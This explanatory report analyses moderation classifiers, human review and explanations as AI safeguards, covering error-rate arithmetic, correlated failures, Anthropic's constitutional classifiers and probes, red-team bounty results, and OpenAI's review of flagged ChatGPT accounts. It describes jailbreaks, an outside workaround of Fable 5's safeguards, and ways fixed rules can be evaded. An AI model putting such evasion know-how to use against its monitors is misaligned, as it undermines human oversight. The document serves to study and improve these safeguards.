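# Output moderation, human review and explanations as safeguards on AI systems: how they work together and whether they reduce harm

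## How the three safeguards work and how their effect can be measured

Organisations that deploy AI systems commonly use three safeguards against harmful output. An output moderation classifier is a model that scores the AI system's output, often together with the user's request, and then blocks the output, flags it or lets it pass. In human-in-the-loop review, a person must or may confirm, change or reject the output before it takes effect. An explanation is information about why the system produced its output, such as a list of weighted factors or a written reason.

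All three safeguards work while the system is in use, after safety training, in which developers adjust the model itself so that it produces less harmful material. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes classifiers on requests and answers as an extra layer that catches what training misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, finds that no technical safeguard prevents harm reliably in all contexts and that some harms may call for several in combination. How much a second or third safeguard adds depends on how the operator arranges them and whether they fail on the same items.

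### One request, from question to action

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a locked car without the key. An owner who has lost the key and a thief could type the same words. The chatbot's model writes an answer, and a classifier scores both the question and the answer. OpenAI's moderation service for developers, for example, gives a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, including advice on how to commit illicit acts. If the answer scores 0.7 in that category and the operator has set the classifier to act above a threshold of 0.6, the exchange goes into a queue.

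A reviewer opens the exchange and reads the text. The reviewer may also see an explanation, such as the phrases that raised the score or a sentence of reasoning. After the reviewer decides, the operator may withhold the answer, warn the user, suspend the account or do nothing. The user may get a notice with a reason, which is a second explanation for a different reader. The user may also appeal, in which case another reviewer looks at the same exchange.

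Systems differ in when they check an answer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings on Amazon's cloud platform for answers that appear piece by piece. In the synchronous mode, the filter scans each piece before the user sees it, which delays the answer. In the asynchronous mode, the user sees each piece immediately and the filter blocks later pieces if it finds a problem, so the user may already have read the harmful part. OpenAI provides moderation scores for a streamed answer only when the whole answer is complete. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than block answers automatically, because a refusal that discusses harmful content can itself be flagged.

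Human review tends to come after automated checks, as Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. Classifiers score requests and answers, and software then looks for patterns across a customer's use, such as repeated attempts to get round the filters. An automated reviewer, often a language model, checks a sample of what the earlier steps flagged, and Microsoft employees may review cases where the automated result does not meet the required confidence level. If they confirm abuse, the customer gets an email and usually a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends access. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to have the human step removed, but Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

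*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for these positions. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Microsoft's employees are on the loop at most, because the chatbot had sent its answer long before anyone looked at it.

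### Thresholds and error rates

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Medical papers instead report specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, and sensitivity, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall". Reviewers also need precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, because neither error rate measures how much of the queue deserves attention. Users are most likely to notice the refusal rate, which is the share of all requests that a safeguard blocks, rightly or wrongly.

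Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, so the operator has to choose a balance between them. In Google's *Safety settings*, developers who build on its Gemini models can choose to block few, some or most of the items that might be unsafe. The setting is based on the probability that an item is unsafe, not on how severe it is. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, one in which a robot punches the speaker and one in which a robot slashes the speaker up. The first might get the higher probability, though many readers would call the second worse. A threshold on such a score is therefore poorly suited to letting mild material through while blocking severe material. Thresholds may also need to change over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its scores and tells developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on them.

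### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Suppose that 10 out of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a classifier flags 95% of the harmful ones and 0.05% of the rest. Reviewers read every flagged exchange. They confirm 80% of the true flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. These figures are invented, and any fractions of an exchange are averages over many such millions.

| Stage | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Precision |
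|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 10 | 999,990 | – |
| The classifier flags | 9.5 | 500 | about 2% |
| The reviewer confirms | 7.6 | 25 | about 23% |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in 2,000 harmless exchanges, but about 98% of its flags are false because harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones. Reviewing the flags takes about 17 hours at two minutes each. Even after this review, three out of four actions are taken against someone whose exchange was harmless.

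OpenAI faces this problem in detecting conversations about suicide and psychosis. A footnote to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same post estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain some indicator of suicidal thinking or intent, which is 50 times as common as the harm in the table. On a million messages with that share, the invented classifier would produce 475 true flags and 500 false ones, a precision of about 49%. Precision changes with the share of harmful traffic even when the classifier stays the same, so a figure from one service is a poor guide to precision on another unless their shares are similar.

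Lowering the threshold catches slightly more harm but adds many hours of review and many more wrong actions. Suppose a lower threshold lets the classifier catch 99% of harmful exchanges but also makes it flag 0.5% of harmless ones. It then catches 9.9 of the 10 harmful exchanges and sends 5,000 false flags to the reviewers, who need 167 hours. After review, the number of harms caught rises from 7.6 to 7.9, and the number of wrong actions rises from 25 to 250.

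### Serial and parallel review

The table shows serial review, in which a second check sees only what the first has flagged. The catch rates of the two checks multiply (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, or 7.6 out of 10), as do their false positive rates (0.0005 × 0.05 = 0.000025, or 25 in a million). *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives the same formula for a sensitive test followed by a more specific one. This approach limits costs even when the second test is slow and expensive, because only people who test positive on the first need it. Human review of flagged output has the same advantage.

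A reviewer at the end of a chain can only remove flags, not add them. The half an exchange that the classifier missed never reaches the queue, and the reviewer may dismiss some true flags by mistake. Statisticians call this arrangement the AND rule because both tests must be positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, note that it cannot raise sensitivity above that of a single test. Serial review raises precision if reviewers confirm true flags more readily than false ones, but the number of harms caught can only stay level or fall. Here it falls from 9.5 to 7.6.

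In parallel review, every item goes through both checks, and either can flag it. If their errors were independent, two classifiers with the rates in the example would together catch 9.975 of the 10 harmful exchanges and produce about 1,000 false flags instead of 500. Using a person as the second check is hardly possible at this scale. Reading a million exchanges at two minutes each would take 33,000 hours, and a reviewer who wrongly flagged 5% of harmless exchanges would add about 50,000 false flags. Parallel human review makes sense when there are fewer items and more is at stake in each, as with medical scans.

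Fanshawe and colleagues also describe a compromise in which only people whose first result was indeterminate get the second test. Microsoft similarly brings in employees when the automated reviewer gives an uncertain result. This saves labour but does not correct errors that the first check makes with high confidence.

### When two checks fail together

The figure of 9.975 assumes that errors are independent, which is often false. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful items will together miss 10% × 10% = 1% only if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same item. If both always miss the same items, the joint miss rate stays at 10%. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the rate for independent checks.

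Work on medical decisions nevertheless commonly assumes that tests err independently, partly because this simplifies the mathematics, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. But when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among the people the first missed, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains. Fanshawe and colleagues give a real example, a stool test for bowel cancer that patients with symptoms took twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If errors were independent, adding a second test would have raised the expected catch to 99%, but the second test missed the same cancer, so the pair still caught 9 of 10. With only ten cancers (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%), the example illustrates the mechanism but settles little about the size of the effect. The overlap had one benefit,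 which was that false alarms also coincided, so the pair correctly cleared 86% of the people without cancer, compared with the 81% expected under independence.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions such as deleting a file or running a command. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those two judges, about the rate expected from independent misses.

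Yang converts such results into a number of effective layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' average miss rate (the geometric mean). Two independent checks count as 2 layers. The two judges count as about 1.3 and the rules with a judge as about 2.1, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. Improving one layer did not guarantee a better stack. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the old rules and three judges had all missed.

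These actions were written for the test, and nobody was trying to evade the checks. Someone who knew the fixed rules could word a dangerous command to get past all 174 of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in the material from outside their intended domain. It is also unclear why the judges overlap. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method, to some actions being hard to judge.

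Language models may also make the same mistakes because they share a background. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies. Buying the second check from another vendor therefore probably helps less than one would hope, and a check that works differently may be better even if it scores worse on its own.

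Human review makes it harder to measure how many dangerous actions a system misses. The checks in Yang's test could answer "review", which hands the action to a person, and one judge did so on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. A handover counts as a catch only if a person is there and decides correctly, and Yang had no data on human reviewers. Counting the handovers as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions. Published miss rates for systems that escalate to people can therefore depend on how handovers are counted.

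### Reviewers, explanations and automation bias

Because people and classifiers work differently, their errors may be close to independent, but this is less likely when the reviewer sees the classifier's verdict first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises psychologists' distinction between its two effects, errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a reviewer makes the first kind of error by confirming a false flag because the score was high, and a supervisor makes the second by taking an empty queue as proof that nothing happened.

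For measurement, overreliance means agreeing with an AI system when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone short of time may follow a system without trusting it much. Because overreliance is a behaviour, researchers can count how often it happens. In its account of research on automation bias, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one such measure, which is how often people abandon a correct first judgement for a wrong suggestion from the system.

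The opposite failure is underreliance, in which people ignore good advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms are often the cause. The table shows why, since a reviewer who dismissed all of those 509 flags unread would be right 98% of the time but would stop no harm.

An explanation is supposed to help the reviewer tell true flags from false ones. There are several kinds:

- Feature attribution gives each input a weight for how far it pushed the result up or down. For a refused loan it might show that two missed payments counted heavily and the applicant's age hardly at all.
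- A heat map does this for images, colouring the regions of an X-ray, say, that most affected the score.
- A counterfactual states what would have changed the result: the loan would have gone through if the applicant had earned 2,000 more a year.
- A written reason is an account in ordinary sentences. Language models produce these fluently, whether or not the reason matches what drove the output.

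That last point applies to some degree to every kind of explanation. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, but a reviewer usually cannot tell a faithful explanation from one that only sounds plausible.

Explanations can reduce harm only by changing the decisions of the people who read them, so their effect has to be measured in those decisions. If an explanation raised the share of true flags that reviewers confirm from 80% to 90%, about 8.6 harms would be caught in the example instead of 7.6. If it also made false flags more convincing, so that reviewers wrongly confirmed 10% of them instead of 5%, the number of wrong actions would double to 50. A survey asking reviewers whether the explanation was helpful cannot distinguish these two effects. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce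 it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces overreliance, which fits the arithmetic of independence, since a judgement formed first cannot copy the machine's mistake.

### Three grades of evidence

Accuracy on a test set is the weakest evidence that a safeguard reduces harm. Researchers collect items, label each as harmful or harmless and count the errors. Yang's results are evidence of this kind. The great advantage of this method is that it reveals the miss rate, because the harmful items that the check let through are labelled. The labels may be unreliable, though. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers on mental health for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Test sets also contain a far higher share of harmful items than ordinary traffic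 does. Half of Yang's actions deserved blocking. On a test set with that mix, the classifier from the worked example would have a precision above 99.9%, compared with 2% on the million exchanges.

The next grade is behaviour in deployment, meaning how many items a safeguard flags, how many requests it refuses and how often reviewers override it. The traffic is real, but the operator sees only what the safeguards bring up. In the example, the operator knows of 509 flags and about 33 actions. It does not know that 2.4 harmful exchanges got through, 1.9 because reviewers judged them harmless and 0.5 because they were never flagged. Fanshawe and colleagues discuss the same problem in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy are biased if mainly people who test positive have their diagnosis checked and the analyst does not correct for this. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges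 hardly helps when harm is this rare. A sample of 10,000 would take 333 hours to read and would have about a 1 in 200 chance of containing a harmful exchange.

Override rates are also ambiguous. A reviewer might change only 1% of a system's outputs because the system makes few mistakes or because the reviewer has stopped reading the outputs.

OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations reports test and live-traffic results for an update to ChatGPT's model. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading found that 91% of the new model's responses met the company's standards, up from 77%. In live traffic, OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in responses that did not fully meet its standards. The company cautions that error rates on the test do not represent average traffic, because it chose conversations likely to go wrong. Both figures describe the model's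 responses and do not measure what happened to the people who read them.

The strongest grade of evidence on whether a safeguard reduces harm comes from counting harm to people and comparing the result with that of a similar group without the safeguard. The comparison group is essential because blocking an answer may not prevent harm: the user may find the information elsewhere, or may never have intended any harm. The comparison can also count harm that safeguards cause, such as that to the 25 people in the example who faced a warning or a suspension over a harmless exchange. Random assignment makes the comparison most convincing. A before-and-after comparison is weaker, since the model, its users and the world may have changed.

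Such evidence is hard to gather when harm is rare. Suppose that one harmful exchange in a hundred leads to an injury. A hundred million exchanges would then cause about 10 injuries with no safeguard and between 2 and 3 with the classifier and the reviewer, if stopping a harmful exchange always prevents the injury it would have caused. Few operators would leave that many exchanges unprotected to measure the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as a key challenge for policymakers. Trials of cancer screening are easier because the disease is far more common among the people screened than harm is in this example, and they can follow both groups and count the cancers missed in each.

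## Anthropic's classifiers against weapons information

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers act while Claude is writing its answer, and no person confirms the decision. This case therefore shows what an output moderation classifier can do without human review or explanations.

Safety training alone does not stop all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it would normally refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers at many steps and could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use.

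### From a written list to a trained classifier

The classifiers are based on a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. The classifier needs the permitted entries to learn not to refuse everything that mentions chemistry.

A language model without safety training then writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples to add variety, and another model generates attacks in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also add harmless conversations written by contractors. With this method, they do not need to collect real requests for weapons information, and they can produce a new training set by changing the list. The weakness is that the examples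 reflect what a language model expects such requests to look like.

The 2025 version had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. After every token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier scored how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the score passed a threshold, the answer stopped. Either classifier could block, so this was parallel review. On a sample of attack prompts, about 14% succeeded against Claude with safety training alone, 2% when the request classifier was added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

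Sharma and colleagues report separate results for two versions of the classifiers. Anthropic paid human red-teamers to look for weaknesses in the first version, and about 183 of them spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was unusable as a product.

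The improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 real conversations, and needed 23.7% more computing. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. As of January 2025, the earlier version had held up against people, but Anthropic had only automated results for the version that was practical to use.

### How the 2026 system scores an answer

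Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that changes both what the classifiers read and how much they cost.

The older classifiers judged the request and the answer separately. An answer can look harmless by itself but harmful beside the request, so the new system uses an exchange classifier, which scores the two together. It reads the request first and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as Claude writes. This made the system harder to defeat but increased the computation the safeguard needs by half, because a larger model now had to process every answer. Most of the remaining design is meant to reduce that computation.

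The main saving comes from a linear probe. As Claude processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations, which Claude needs anyway to choose the next token. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers at token $t$, $W$ contains the weights and $b$ is a constant. The sum $z_t$, called a logit, can take any value, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and −4 gives about 2%.

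This is very little arithmetic by the standards of language models. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. During training, the system therefore averages the logits over a window of $M = 16$ tokens:

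$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it each score −4. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average over all 16 tokens is −3.25, which gives about 4%. A passage that is harmful throughout keeps its high score. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead of a window, so it stores only one number between tokens.

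### Why the training spares harmless openings

Training labels create another difficulty, because each one marks a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges share the same innocent opening, but only one later turns harmful. If every token counts equally, the opening appears once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless", and training pushes its score towards 50%. A probe trained this way would give ordinary openings scores that are too high.

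Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the tokens unequally in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t \cdot \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes wrong predictions. It equals $-\log p$ for a harmful exchange and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, where $p$ is the predicted probability of harm. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are largest on the tokens where the probe predicts the highest probability of harm. The temperature $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate on those tokens.

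Suppose, for example, that a harmful exchange has only three scored positions, with smoothed logits of −5, −5 and 3, and the harm appears only at the last. With equal weights, each of the two innocent positions would add about 1.67 to the loss and the last would add about 0.02, so training would mostly push the classifier to score the innocent opening as harmful. With the softmax weights, each innocent position has a weight of about 0.0003 and adds only about 0.002, so the opening's low scores barely increase the loss.

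If the same three scores came from a harmless exchange, the last position would be a false alarm with nearly all the weight, so the loss would be about 3. This heavy penalty makes sense for a system that checks answers as they appear, because a single flag blocks everything that follows. In tests on a fixed set of attacks, smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

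### Escalation and the final score

The probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This arrangement is called a cascade. On real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. Most escalations can be false alarms without causing much trouble, because escalation takes only a little computing and the user does not notice it.

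An earlier two-stage version used a small language model as its first stage. That model was a third the size of the second-stage classifier, but it had to process everything and accounted for about 77% of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that compute.

For an escalated exchange, the system combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

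Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0, and the probe gives 2. If the larger classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If it gives −2, the final score is 0.2 and the answer stops. The larger classifier can therefore overrule the probe only if its own score is low enough, whereas in ordinary serial review the second check decides alone. As in any serial arrangement, an exchange that the probe does not escalate never reaches the larger classifier.

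Combining the scores helps because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, their scores had a lower rank correlation than those of two external classifiers of different sizes. If two scores are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + *r*)/2 times that of one score, so a correlation of 0.9 would leave 95% of the variance and 0.5 would leave 75%. In the test, adding the probe to the Haiku classifier reduced successful attacks far more than adding a second external classifier did, and it used less compute.

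The likely reason is that the external classifier processes only the text, while the probe measures Claude's internal activations as it processes the text. Yang's combination of fixed rules and a language-model judge had a similar advantage over two judges. Anthropic's result is more striking because the probe was trained on another external classifier's scores and might have been expected to copy that classifier's errors. However, the researchers chose the best weighting for each pair using the same exchanges on which they compared the pairs, which somewhat inflates every pair's results. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. This is plausible, but a fixed set of old attacks cannot test it because the people who wrote them were not responding to the new system.

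### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, meaning that the system scored real traffic without acting on it. Separately, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system, with rewards of up to $35,000. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

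| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
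| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the system needs less computing than before. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% when the system guards the company's larger model, Claude Opus 4.

The evidence on robustness is weaker, because the rates depend on so few vulnerabilities. If attempts are treated as independent and the final system were no stronger than the previous generation, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in seven. The test conditions also differed. The systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems. It also gave those later testers practice questions and marking schemes, which probably helped them. The final system may well be the strongest of the four, but these counts alone are not enough to establish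 that.

None of the 569,000 attempts in the bounty programme produced a universal jailbreak against the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found several, with considerable effort and automated tools. This result, reported in a footnote, matters more than the ranking. The programme also found no universal jailbreak against the final system, but it had missed those that worked on the cascade, its predecessor. A bounty programme measures how hard a system is to break for the people who take part, and a well-funded attacker may be more capable than they are.

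### What a refusal rate leaves out

The 0.05% figure is the share of all queries that the system would refuse. Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. The two rates differ, but wrongful refusals cannot outnumber all refusals, so if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

However, the refusal rate does not measure precision, because it counts justified and mistaken refusals together. It also does not measure the miss rate on real traffic.

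Anthropic's summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was an increase over Claude's existing refusals, and it came from a system that guarded only against chemical weapons. The last-generation system in the table had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a few users. If one query in 200 concerned professional chemistry or biology, and all the refusals fell on those queries, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 10% of them. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but refusals do fall disproportionately on such queries. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe flagged more harmless science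 requests than the external classifiers did. Anthropic tells users of Sonnet 4.5 to be careful with biology-related content and warns that encoded data, including the identifiers that version-control tools give to each saved change, can trigger the filters.

None of these figures measures harm to people. The red-team results depend on a language model that compares each answer with a list of expected details, and Sharma and colleagues found that long, rambling answers could score well but have little practical use. They make one attempt to connect the scores to real danger, which they present only as an illustration. They treat making a weapon as a series of steps and assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which was the success rate of their best red-teamer. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of getting all the details for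 ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The protection would be much weaker if an attacker could keep trying at each step until something worked.

Reports from deployment do not show whether blocking users prevents harm. In 2026 Anthropic blocked several users whose activity resembled research on biological weapons, but it does not know whether they intended to make a weapon, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

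### False positives for biologists and security staff

The burden on legitimate users became much more visible in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains this approach. The company judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it preferred a very broad classifier to a delay of weeks or months. When a query to Fable 5 is blocked, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. A low threshold for blocking is easier to defend because a false positive then leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

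In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The drop was largest for questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so it remained unsuitable for professional research in those fields.

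Cybersecurity researchers also complained publicly at the launch that Fable blocked benign tasks, SC Media reported. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

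Anthropic has published the categories behind these cybersecurity decisions. They range from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, to benign uses, such as debugging. The high-risk and low-risk categories in between cover activities that serve both attackers and defenders. Penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a system with the owner's permission, is high-risk. The owner's permission makes it legitimate, but a classifier that reads only the conversation has no reliable way to check that permission, so better training can improve its decisions only up to a point.

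Anthropic has responded by checking the person instead. *Made with Fable 5.1* announces access programmes that let vetted biologists and security specialists use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards in their fields. The announcement also says that Fable 5.1 produces 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but later uses the same figure for interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the fall comes from a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities, which reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

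Anthropic's current guidance, which also covers Fable 5.2, is cautious. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells security users to expect high fallback rates and does not recommend the models for professional biology. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. Users pay for some blocked requests, including those that the biology classifier stops before any answer appears. Anthropic's percentages are all relative reductions, so they do not give the share of a biologist's legitimate requests that Fable still redirects, which a laboratory would need to know before relying on it.

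### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

Anthropic's August update took several weeks because the classifier learns a new rule only through new training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models released in October 2025, avoids that step. The operator supplies a written policy with each item, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. The operator can change a rule by editing the policy. The model also writes out its reasoning, which a reviewer can check, although the written reasons may not reflect how it reached the verdict.

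Writing out reasons for every item is slow and takes far more computing than a probe does. OpenAI itself says that this approach can also be less accurate on complex risks than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues compared trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they instructed to act as a classifier without special training. One version reasoned step by step and another saw 32 examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of these versions, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. That comparison is old, however, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to apply policies, so gpt-oss-safeguard may do better than a general model with instructions.

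A cascade can combine the two approaches by reserving the slow model for a small share of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI already uses a lightweight filter to find exchanges on dangerous topics, such as biology, and runs a more compute-intensive check only on those. Anthropic's probe screens for signs of a harmful exchange rather than a dangerous topic, so fewer ordinary biology questions should reach the second stage.

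Benchmarks give limited help to operators choosing between open moderation models. *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) combines existing datasets into a test called GuardEval, which covers hate speech, bias, jailbreaks and other problems. On requests, the paper's own model scored 0.83, compared with 0.64 for a 2024 version of OpenAI's moderation service and 0.61 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. On answers, it scored 0.79 and the other two scored below 0.60. However, it had a considerable advantage because it was trained on data from the same collection.

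These scores are macro F1, the average across categories of a number that combines precision with the share of harmful items caught. Machlovi and colleagues warn that blocking too many legitimate questions is itself a failure, but F1 is a poor measure of it. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful items in a category with 50% precision has an F1 of 0.64, and so does one that catches only 50% with 90% precision. The first would frustrate many more legitimate users, and the second would let through five times as many harmful items.

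## ChatGPT's flagged conversations and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Anthropic's weapons classifiers stop an answer without human review. OpenAI adds human review for ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Software flags a conversation, trained staff read it, and the company decides whether to close the account, tell a parent or call the police. The user normally has ChatGPT's answer by then, so the review can prevent harm only through what OpenAI does next.

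In June 2025 OpenAI reviewed a ChatGPT account and banned it without contacting the police. In February 2026 the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Few cases link a safeguard's decisions so directly to deaths, but a single case has no comparison group and cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

### From a flag to a ban or a referral

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known harmful ones. Trained reviewers then read each flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses reviewers because software can pick up a worrying signal without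 capturing intent or nuance.

A reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for more detailed human review. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

A small share of cases shows signs of serious harm outside the chat. Staff investigate these further and assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The statement does not list the structured criteria.

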